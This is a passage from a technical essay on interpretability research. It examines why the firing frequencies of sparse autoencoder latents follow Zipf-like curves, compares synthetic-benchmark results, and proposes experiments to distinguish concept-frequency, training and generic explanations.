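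This result is good evidence for the concept-frequency account's claim that SAEs learn common features first, but it is evidence against the claim that a dictionary of N latents holds the N most frequent features. In three designs, over 90% of the latents did not closely match any planted feature, yet they could still fire and take up places on a rank plot.

Korznikov and colleagues do not report the latents' firing frequencies in either version. These would be especially informative in the equal-frequency version, where every planted feature has the same frequency. TopK's latents should fire about equally often there, because nearly every one matches a planted feature. If BatchTopK's latents had a steep frequency curve on the same data, training would have to be the cause.

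### A log-uniform distribution is not Zipf's law

Korznikov and colleagues chose log-uniform frequencies to imitate the long tail of firing frequencies in real SAEs, but the resulting curve is not a power law. With N features, a highest frequency f_max and a lowest frequency f_min, the r-th most frequent feature has approximately the frequency

f(r) = f_max (f_min / f_max)^(r/N)

Frequency therefore falls exponentially with rank. On logarithmic axes the slope is

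−(r/N) ln(f_max / f_min)

which is −9.9 r/N for their range. The slope is −0.1 at the top 1% of features, −1 at the top 10% and −5 at the median. In the histogram over log frequency, every tenfold range contains the same number of features, about 744, without the tenfold growth of a Zipf law.

The benchmark *SynthSAEBench* uses a different shape again. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a rank exponent s of 0.5 and frequencies from 40% down to 0.05%. These settings don't fit a pure power law, because with s = 0.5 frequency would fall by a factor of √16,384 = 128 from the first rank to the last, but the stated range is a factor of 800. The benchmark rescales the probabilities to fit that range, which makes the curve's average slope on log-log axes −0.69 instead of −0.5.

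| Test data | Features | Shape of planted frequencies | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | log-uniform | 6.3% | 0.0003% |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | Zipf-like, s = 0.5 | 40% | 0.05% |

The rarest feature in *SynthSAEBench* is over 100 times as common as the rarest feature in the log-uniform data. An SAE that does well on one may do badly on the other for reasons unrelated to its design.

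### Success on SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* also makes its features more realistic than independent random ones. It arranges 10,880 of its features in 128 trees, where a narrower feature can be present only when its parent is, and adds weak correlations between features. It recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents, on the grounds that real dictionaries also have fewer latents than a language model has features.

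The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect its closest planted feature. A latent with that score fires at most 1.27 times as often as its feature is present, if it never misses the feature (precision 0.79), and at least 0.79 times as often, if it never fires falsely (recall 0.79). Errors of this size would hardly show on a plot that covers several orders of magnitude. If SAEs on language models were equally accurate for frequent and rare features, their curves would closely follow the frequencies of the features they had learned.

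However, 0.88 is an average for the best design at its best sparsity, and a few poor detectors among the rare features could still distort the tail. A higher L0 also raised recall and lowered precision, so latents fired more often relative to their features, as Chanin and colleagues had observed for first letters in Gemma-2-2B. Linear probes trained on the correct labels did better on the 4,096 most frequent features. They averaged 0.98 precision and 0.97 recall, so a typical probe would fire almost as often as its feature occurs. The activations therefore contain the information needed to recover these frequencies, and the SAEs lose some of it.

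None of this can confirm that concepts in real text follow Zipf's law. The benchmark is built on the assumption that they do, partly because of Ayonrinde's fit to SAE latents. The exponent in that fit (s ≈ 1.0) is about twice the benchmark's. The benchmark's tests do not vary the exponent. One multiplies all firing probabilities by the same factor, which leaves the slope unchanged.

Chanin uses the same data to check other benchmarks and assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. This is the one-latent-per-feature model, and the log-uniform experiment suggests that whether it holds depends heavily on the type of SAE.

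### Changing the exponent

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 per input. They varied the rank exponent, using values of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. They justify the unequal frequencies with a study of how often concepts occur in web training data, which avoids the circularity of justifying them with SAE latents.

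The recovery score pairs each planted feature with a different latent and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs, so a perfect score is 1. Random directions would score roughly 0.15, judging by the typical overlap between the closest random directions in *SynthSAEBench*, which has the same number of dimensions.

| Exponent s | TopK, 3,072 features | TopK, 12,288 features | ReLU, 3,072 features | ReLU, 12,288 features |
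|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal) | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

With 3,072 features, recovery falls as the frequencies become more unequal, but with 12,288 features, TopK does better when they are unequal. The SAE probably cannot learn so many equally common features in the available training, but it can learn the most common ones if they are much more common than the rest. The scores average over all features, so they do not show directly which ones the SAEs missed.

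When all features were equally frequent, TopK SAEs nearly failed on the data of Choi and colleagues, which had 16 features per dimension. This seems to conflict with the results of Korznikov and colleagues, whose TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of features even with 32 per dimension. But the SAEs of Choi and colleagues had almost four times as many features to learn, in more dimensions, from a pool of one million inputs. Success with equal frequencies on a small problem may therefore not carry over to a larger one.

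The steepest setting also exceeds the limit that L0 places on a pure Zipf law. With s = 1, 3,072 features and an average of 60 features present per input, the formula gives the most frequent feature a probability of about 7. Choi and colleagues cap all probabilities at 1, so the six most frequent features are present in every input and the average falls to about 49. The head of the distribution is therefore flat, even though the researchers deliberately used a Zipf law to generate the data.

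### Correct directions, wrong frequencies

The same experiments show that an SAE can find the right directions while its latents fire at the wrong rate. With s = 0.5 and 3,072 features, the ReLU SAE scored 0.97 for directions, close to perfect. But its L0 was 113 on data with 60 features per input, so its latents fired almost twice as often, on average, as the features were present.

The encoder caused most of the excess. Choi and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with a search for the best activations for each input separately. The search looks for the non-negative list z that minimises

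½‖x − W_dec z − b‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where b is the decoder's offset, and improves z in many small steps instead of calculating it in one pass. L0 fell from 113 to 70. The correlation between the latents' activations and the true feature strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

This is the clearest evidence from planted features that training affects firing frequencies. The features, their frequencies and the dictionary stayed the same, and only the method of calculating activations changed. The effect on the shape of the curve is less clear, and depends on whether the excess was proportionally the same for common and rare features.

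Choi and colleagues also used this search throughout training, in a method called ConSDL. After each search, ConSDL readjusts the strengths of the chosen latents without the sparsity penalty. An extra loss term discourages latents that fire together from pointing in similar directions. ConSDL recovered the planted features and their strengths almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of size and exponent. The data therefore contained enough information to recover the features, and the common SAE designs failed on the harder combinations because of how they learn.

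A latent that reproduces its feature's strength on every input also fires as often as the feature occurs. On data like these, the ConSDL curve should therefore closely match the planted one for any exponent. But Choi and colleagues point out that real activations may contain more concepts, more unequal frequencies and structure that is not a sum of directions.

### Latents that recur with a different random seed

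Another control changes only the SAE's random starting values. If the latents are concepts in the language model, a second SAE should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Only about 30% of the latents in an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, recurred with a different seed.

Choi and colleagues found similar instability in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They trained each SAE with three seeds and matched its latents across the runs. Each dictionary had 12,288 latents. In the ReLU SAE, about 4,000 of them (roughly a third) had an average similarity above 0.7 to their counterparts, compared with about 9,000 in ConSDL.

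A rank plot does not show which latent holds each rank, so two SAEs could have nearly identical curves even if most of their latents were different. This would suggest that the curve depends more on the data and the training procedure than on any particular set of concepts. The different latents could still all respond to real properties of the input. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a small dictionary had one latent for golden retrievers, while a larger one had six related latents for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. SAEs trained with different seeds might likewise divide the same subject in different but equally sensible ways. If the splits are even, the slope of the curve stays the same.

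Frequent latents probably recur across seeds more often than rare ones. In the synthetic data of Choi and colleagues, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the planted features, at 0.90 for directions. In the log-uniform experiment, nearly all the recovered features were frequent. This evidence is indirect, because the correlation compares whole dictionaries trained by different methods on different data, not individual latents within one dictionary. If the link holds within real dictionaries, the head of the curve consists mainly of latents that reappear in every run, and the tail, which contains most of the dictionary, consists largely of latents that a different seed would replace.

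## Experiments that would tell the three accounts apart

All three accounts can explain a curve with a flat head, a fairly straight middle and a steep tail, so measuring the curve more accurately will not tell them apart. They differ in their predictions about which latents are frequent and about what happens when a researcher changes the text, the language model or the SAE.

The table shows what each account predicts for seven experiments. A "random encoder" is an SAE whose encoder directions stay fixed at their random starting values, as in the frozen-encoder baseline of Korznikov and colleagues.

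| Experiment | Concept-frequency account | Training account | Generic account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regress latent frequency on concept frequency | Slope near 1 on log scales | Slope depends on the SAE's settings | Slope no higher than with a random encoder |
| 2. Retrain the SAE on text where chosen concepts are equally common | Rare concepts gain latents, and all the matched latents fire about equally often on that text | On the same test text, matched latents fire at different rates than before | Frequencies stay as spread out as before |
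| 3. Plant equally frequent features | Latents fire equally often | Frequencies spread out during training | Frequencies are spread out even with a random encoder |
| 4. Compare full curves across altered models, SAEs and texts | Only a trained model on real text gives the usual curve | Curve changes with the SAE, not with the model or text | Similar curve in every condition |
| 5. Vary width, L0, activation rule and seed | Exponent stays the same | Exponent moves | Exponent moves as it does with a random encoder |
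| 6. Track latents while the SAE trains | Each latent settles at its concept's frequency | Frequent latents grow faster | Percentage changes are random |
| 7. Compare latents at one level of a hierarchy | Frequencies differ as the concepts' do | Differences depend on the SAE's settings | Frequencies are equal, or differ without regard to meaning |

No published study appears to have fully carried out the experiment in any row. Researchers have done parts of rows 2 to 5, and studies of training checkpoints come close to row 6. Nobody seems to have done rows 1 or 7.

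### Latent frequency against concept frequency

For the regression, a researcher picks several hundred concepts and counts each one in a large text without using the SAE. The next step is to find the latent that best matches each concept, count its firings on the same text, and fit

ln f = constant + β ln p

where f is the latent's frequency and p the concept's. If concepts have rank exponent s, their latents have exponent βs. With β = 1 the latents inherit the slope of the concepts, and with β = 0.7 a slope of −1 becomes −0.7. Templeton and colleagues related a concept's frequency to whether it had a latent, but not to how often that latent fired.

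The matching step can easily predetermine the result. If a latent has frequency f and a concept has frequency p, the latent's F1 score for that concept cannot exceed 2 min(f, p)/(f + p). A researcher who accepts only matches with an F1 of at least 0.8 therefore accepts only latents whose frequency is within a factor of 1.5 of the concept's, and the slope would be close to 1 under any account. A safer method is to train a linear probe for the concept, using equal numbers of examples with and without it, and choose the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to the probe's.

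Suppose the researcher uses 400 concepts, spread evenly on a log scale from one in a thousand tokens to one in a million. The standard deviation of ln p is then about 2. If latents scatter around the line by a factor of e (a standard deviation of 1 in ln f), the standard error of β is 1/(2√400), or 0.025, which is easily small enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from 0.7. Errors in the concept counts are a bigger danger because they flatten the line. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in ln p multiply the slope by 4/4.25, or 0.94, and errors with a standard deviation of 1 multiply it by 0.8.

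A slope far from 1 or a very large scatter would count against the concept-frequency account. A slope that stayed the same at every L0 and under every activation rule would count against the training account. A much higher slope for the trained SAE than for the random encoder would count against the generic account. A random direction that responds to ytterbium also fires on many other things, so its frequency should hardly depend on how common ytterbium is.

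### How many tokens a rare latent needs

A latent with firing frequency f fires Nf times on average in a sample of N tokens. If firings are independent, the relative standard error of the measured frequency is 1/√(Nf), so an error of 10% requires 100 firings. For a latent that fires once per million tokens, that means 100 million tokens. A 95% chance of measuring the frequency to within 10% of its true value requires 1.96² times as many, or about 384 million.

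Because firings come in bursts, the real requirement is higher. If b is the number of firings in a burst, the required number of tokens is

N = D / (f ε²), with D = E[b²] / E[b]

where ε is the relative standard error. For bursts of exactly 20 firings, D is 20. If burst lengths vary and follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 20, D is 39, because the long bursts add most of the noise.

| Pattern of firing | Tokens for a standard error of 10% | Tokens for 95% confidence of being within 10% |
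|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 million | 384 million |
| Bursts of exactly 20 | 2 billion | 7.7 billion |
| Bursts averaging 20 | 3.9 billion | 15 billion |

Ayonrinde's sample of 100 million tokens is therefore just large enough in the best case. Such a latent has a 90% chance of never firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens.

The regression itself needs less data. With 25 independent firings per latent, the counting error is about 20%, which would raise the scatter around the line only from 1 to 1.02. Counting the concept and the latent on the same text also helps, because both counts rise when the sample happens to include a document on the subject.

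Measuring recall takes even less compute, because a researcher can search a corpus for 400 mentions of a rare concept and run the model only on the passages that contain them. At 512 tokens per passage, this takes about 205,000 tokens instead of 400 million. This shortcut doesn't work for precision, because false firings can occur anywhere in the corpus.

### Making concepts equally common in the training text

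It is tempting to test the concept-frequency account by running an existing SAE on new text, such as legal contracts, and checking whether latents for legal terms fire more often. They will, but this tests nothing. If a share w of the text is legal, any latent fires with frequency

f = w f_legal + (1 − w) f_other

where f_legal and f_other are its frequencies on the two kinds of text. The formula holds for every fixed rule that turns an activation into a yes or a no. A random direction that happens to fire on 3% of legal tokens and 1% of other tokens would go from 1.2% to 2.8% if the legal share rose from 10% to 90%. The ranking of latents would change too. All three accounts predict this, so a new ranking on new text is no evidence for any of them.

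The researcher therefore has to retrain the SAE. One design takes 200 concepts with natural frequencies from one in a thousand to one in a million, and trains an SAE on documents sampled so that each concept occurs about once in 32,000 tokens. A second SAE with the same settings trains on ordinary text, and both SAEs then run on both kinds of text. The researcher compares the two SAEs on the same text, since only their training text differs.

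If a latent's frequency depends only on its concept, the two SAEs should show similar frequencies for any concept that has a latent in both. A large difference would count against the concept-frequency account, while close agreement would count against the training account. It would count against the generic account if concepts that had been rare gained latents of their own.

Under this design, each concept would occur about 32,000 times in a training set of one billion tokens. Finding that many natural occurrences of the rarest concepts would require a source corpus of 32 billion tokens. With a smaller corpus, the researcher would have to repeat documents, and the SAE might learn those particular documents instead of the concept.

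The closest published experiment is by Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They started from a public SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on Gemma-2B's activations on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They retrieved 13.9 million tokens from the same collection that resembled a small sample of physics papers, and trained the SAE on them for another 1,000 steps. For comparison, they further trained another SAE on the full collection.

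For each latent, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that its direction most promotes in the model's output. They then checked how many tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. At an L0 of 100, the SAE trained on physics text covered many more of the rare tokens, which were often physics terms.

This experiment separates two factors that varied together in the evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet, where a concept that was rare in the SAE's training text was also rare in the language model's. Here the language model and the dictionary size stayed the same, so the frequency of a concept in the SAE's training text affects whether it gets a latent. But all physics vocabulary became more common at once, so the experiment cannot show how a latent's frequency changes when a single concept's frequency is set to a chosen value. A list of output tokens also does not show when a latent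 fires.

A second experiment in the same paper changed the weight of each token instead of the text. The usual loss is an average over the N tokens of a batch. Muhamed and colleagues replaced it with a "tilted" loss,

(1/t) ln[(1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ)]

where Lᵢ is the loss on token i and t sets the strength of the tilt. Near t = 0 this is the ordinary average, and for very large t it approaches the largest loss in the batch. With t = 5, a token with a loss of 2 gets 148 times the weight of a token with a loss of 1. The SAE therefore concentrates on whatever it reconstructs badly, which often means rare tokens.

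Muhamed and colleagues plotted activation counts against rank on physics papers. Latents trained with a large tilt fired more broadly than those trained with the ordinary loss, although the language model, the retrieved text and the test text were the same. This supports the training account. But if L0 on the test text also rose, part of the change is in the total number of firings rather than the shape of the curve.

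Neither experiment changed what the language model had learned. Experiments with formal languages can, because the experimenter writes the grammar and can train a new model in minutes or hours. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) uses a probabilistic grammar, a set of rewriting rules each with a chosen probability, to generate English-like sentences. A two-layer model was trained on these sentences, and SAEs with 256 latents then decomposed its 128-dimensional activations. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, did similar work with three formal languages, including one of nested brackets. They often found interpretable latents, but the results were highly sensitive to the training setup.

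Both papers study which properties SAEs recover, not how often latents fire. To answer the frequency question with the same setup, researchers could train one language model on text with equal rule probabilities and another on text with unequal ones, then train two SAEs for each model, one on each kind of text. If only the language model's training text affected how often latents fire, the usual explanation in terms of SAE training would be wrong.

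### Equally frequent planted features

Synthetic data give the cleanest version of the test, because every feature can have exactly the same frequency. Korznikov et al. and Choi et al. planted equal-frequency features, but they reported how well the SAEs recovered them, not how often the latents fired.

*SynthSAEBench* could supply the data, since it lets users give every feature the same firing probability. With 16,384 features and an L0 of 34, each feature would be present in 0.21% of samples. In a test of one million samples, a latent that tracked its feature perfectly would fire about 2,075 times, give or take 46. Chance would not explain a deviation of more than about 7% from the average. The benchmark generates 300,000 samples per second, and training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100.

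The researcher first has to switch off the benchmark's hierarchy. If a child feature were as common as its parent, the two would always occur together, and no SAE could separate them. Four mutually exclusive children also cannot each be as common as their parent.

The size of the dictionary also matters. With the recommended 4,096 latents and an L0 of 34, the average latent would have to fire on 0.83% of samples, four times as often as any feature is present. Setting L0 to 8.5 removes this mismatch. A narrow SAE may still merge several features into one latent, since mixtures reduce its reconstruction error. A latent that fires on any of m independent rare features has about m times their frequency, so merging would produce latents with frequencies near multiples of 0.21%.

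Equal latent frequencies would count against both rival accounts. A wide spread would count against the concept-frequency account, and comparing the trained SAE with the random encoder would show which rival it favours. If the spread is just as wide in the random encoder, training is not needed to explain it, but if it appears only in the trained SAE, it would have to come from training.

### Full curves from altered models and texts

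Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. have trained most of the SAEs that this comparison needs, with random weights in the language model or in the SAE, but the frequency of every latent is still missing. All the SAEs should have the same number of latents and the same k, so that the average frequency is equal and only the shape of the distribution can differ. The largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions is a convenient measure of the difference in shape. Comparing SAEs that differ only in their random seed shows how large a gap to expect by chance.

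Another useful experiment would be to train an SAE on a language model's activations for shuffled text. Putting all the tokens of a corpus in random order keeps each token as common as before but removes phrases, topics and arguments. The SAE could still learn latents for individual tokens. If its frequency curve matched the one from ordinary text, token frequencies would be enough to explain the shape.

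A milder alternative is text from a random grammar, which has sentence structure but no meaning. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives a log-normal distribution of word frequencies for such grammars. Its local exponent changes so slowly with frequency that the curve resembles Zipf's law over a long range. The text would therefore have realistic word frequencies without the experimenter imposing them.

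Another experiment could compare checkpoints of a single model. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 32 for six checkpoints of a language model, from step 10 to step 988,240. With these settings, the average latent fires on one token in 1,024 at every checkpoint. If the frequency curve already had its final shape at step 10, what the model learned after that step could not be the reason for the shape.

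If the curve appeared only for a trained model on real text, that would count against the generic account. If the curve still appeared when each token's embedding was replaced with fresh noise, the concept-frequency account could not explain it. If changing the text or the language model altered the curve while the SAE's settings stayed the same, that would be evidence against the training account.

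Several accounts could explain a match between the frequency curves of trained and random models. A supporter of the concept-frequency account could argue that words are concepts too, and that they survive in a random model. A researcher can test this by excluding every latent that fires mostly on a single vocabulary entry and comparing the two models' curves for the remaining latents.

### Width, sparsity, activation rule and seed

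Published results conflict on whether the exponent changes with dictionary width. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* found that it hardly changed, though k grew in proportion to the dictionary. Ayonrinde could reuse similar values of s and q for dictionaries 4 to 32 times as wide as the activation, though s was fixed at 1 in the experiments. But Michaud, Gorton and McGrath found that the slope changed from −0.74 to −0.57 between two Gemma Scope SAEs, the second with a dictionary twice as large.

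That last change may come from the way the slope was measured. They used ranks 100 to 10,000 in both dictionaries. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, this range runs from the top 0.6% to the top 61%, but in one of 32,768 it ends at the top 31% and so leaves out more of the steep tail. Suppose that both dictionaries have log-normal frequencies with the same log-standard deviation σ. The average slope between two ranks is

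−σ (z₁ − z₂) / ln(r₂/r₁)

where z₁ and z₂ are the positions of ranks r₁ and r₂ on the normal curve, in standard deviations above the mean. This gives −0.60σ for the smaller dictionary and −0.48σ for the larger one. With σ = 1.2, the slopes are −0.73 and −0.58, almost exactly the measured values. The exponent can therefore appear to move when the distribution has only shifted to lower frequencies without changing shape.

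A proper test would vary one setting at a time and fit the curve over the same share of the dictionary in each SAE. It would also report σ or another measure of spread, since a single exponent describes a log-normal poorly. If the shape stayed the same across widths, sparsity levels and activation rules, the training account's main prediction would be wrong. A large change in shape on the same text would count against the concept-frequency account, unless the wider or denser SAE had learned additional concepts. The regression of latent frequency on concept frequency could show whether it had.

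Training SAEs with different random seeds tests whether they learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose found seed dependence in three language models, and found that TopK SAEs shared fewer latents across seeds than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Under all three accounts, different sets of latents can have the same frequency curve, so identical curves across seeds would not help tell the accounts apart.

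### Growth while the SAE trains

To test what the rich-get-richer explanation predicts about individual latents, a researcher can save the SAE at perhaps 20 points during training and count every latent's firings on the same held-out text each time.

The fixed total under TopK complicates the prediction. Suppose that each latent's frequency would grow at a rate proportional to f^γ, and that the limit on L0 then scales all latents back by the same percentage. The relative growth of a latent is

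(1/f) df/dt = g (f^(γ−1) − A)

where g is a constant and A is the same for all latents at a given time. If γ is exactly 1, growth is proportional to current frequency, A equals 1, and no latent's frequency changes. Inequality increases only if γ is above 1, so that frequent latents gain a larger percentage than rare ones. If γ is below 1, the rare latents catch up. The test is therefore whether relative growth rises with current frequency, and plain proportional growth would not support the explanation.

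Counting noise can hide the effect, because a latent that fires unusually often in one sample by chance will seem to decline afterwards. To avoid this, the researcher can measure current frequency on half of the text and growth on the other.

An intervention would be stronger evidence. Before training, the researcher could raise the encoder offsets of a random 5% of latents so that they start out firing twice as often. If this advantage grew, early luck would matter, as in the training account. If it disappeared, that would fit latents settling at the frequencies of their concepts. If it stayed the same on average, the latents might be drifting by random percentages, like incomes in Champernowne's model.

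Published studies have followed dictionaries through the training of the language model rather than the training of the SAE. They also had to solve the problem that separately trained SAEs number their latents differently, which *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports for 32 SAEs trained on separate snapshots of Pythia-160M.

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept each latent's number the same across checkpoints by starting each SAE from the finished SAE of the previous checkpoint. In Pythia-410M, latents for single tokens, such as "century", existed from the start, while latents for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. The same method could track how often each latent fires over training, but the paper tracks the latents' meanings and directions instead. It also leaves out dead and extremely rare latents, which a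 study of growth would need to include.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder with up to 98,304 latents on 32 checkpoints of a language model. A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint, but all checkpoints share one set of latents. Most latents either existed from the start or began to form around step 1,000. Before that step, the language model mainly learned the frequencies of individual tokens and token pairs.

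These crosscoders are poorly suited to measuring firing frequencies. All 32 checkpoints contribute to one pre-activation, so a latent can fire differently at two checkpoints only because the length of its decoder direction changes the threshold. The loss also discourages frequent latents directly. For a latent with estimated frequency ω, the penalty is proportional to

ω(1 + ω/ω₀)

so the average penalty per firing is twice as high at ω = ω₀ as for a very rare latent. Part of any flattening at the head of the curve would come from this formula.

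Sharing a dictionary can also affect the rare end of the frequency distribution. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), crosscoders for two or three checkpoints had more dead latents when the checkpoints were further apart in training. A growth study is therefore simpler with one language model and one SAE.

### Latents at the same level of a hierarchy

In the simplest version of random typing, words of the same length are equally common, unlike words in real language. For latents, the equivalent is to compare concepts at the same level of a hierarchy. In the earlier example of a feature tree, all latents at one level fire equally often, so the whole curve comes from differences between levels.

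Chemical elements are a good example, since none is a subtype of another. The researcher would find a latent for as many elements as possible, measure the spread of their frequencies, and compare their order with independent counts of the elements in the text. The same procedure works for countries, diseases or dog breeds. Because the latents being compared are about equally general, it also avoids much of the distortion from absorption, which makes general latents fire less often than their concepts occur.

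Equal frequencies within each group would count against the concept-frequency account, because the concepts are not equally common. A wide spread would rule out only the simplest version of the generic account, a tree with equal branches. A supporter could make the branches unequal, since random typing also gives words of the same length different frequencies when some letters are more likely than others. The order of the latents by frequency is harder for the generic account to explain. By Piantadosi's criterion, a theory has to predict which items are common, and a process that ignores meaning does not predict that iron will rank above ytterbium. If the latents followed the frequency order of the concepts in SAEs with very different settings, the training account could not explain it either.

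*SynthSAEBench* could show whether the method works before anyone applies it to a language model. Its trees have 128 features at the top level and 512, 2,048 and 8,192 at the levels below. A feature is by design never more common than its parent, so level and frequency are related. The researcher would need to compare latents within each level instead of pooling them.

### When more than one account is right

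A slope of 1 in the regression would show that latents inherit the frequencies of concepts, but not why concepts have those frequencies. They could come from a generic process, as word frequencies may, and no experiment on SAEs could rule that out. Evidence that training caused absorption would not count against the generic explanation either, since absorption gives a tree of features the structure of random typing.

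For latents that match a concept, a researcher can measure how much each influence contributes. Since f = p × recall / precision,

ln f = ln p + ln(recall / precision)

If the two terms on the right are independent, their variances sum to the variance of ln f. For example, if their standard deviations are 2 and 1, concept frequency accounts for 4/5 of the variance and imperfect detection for 1/5. If the terms are correlated, the researcher also has to report their covariance, because it changes the slope of the curve. Repeating the measurement on SAEs trained with different settings would show how much those settings affect the second term. Latents that match no concept need a separate count, and if they make up most of the dictionary, the split applies to only a small part of the curve.
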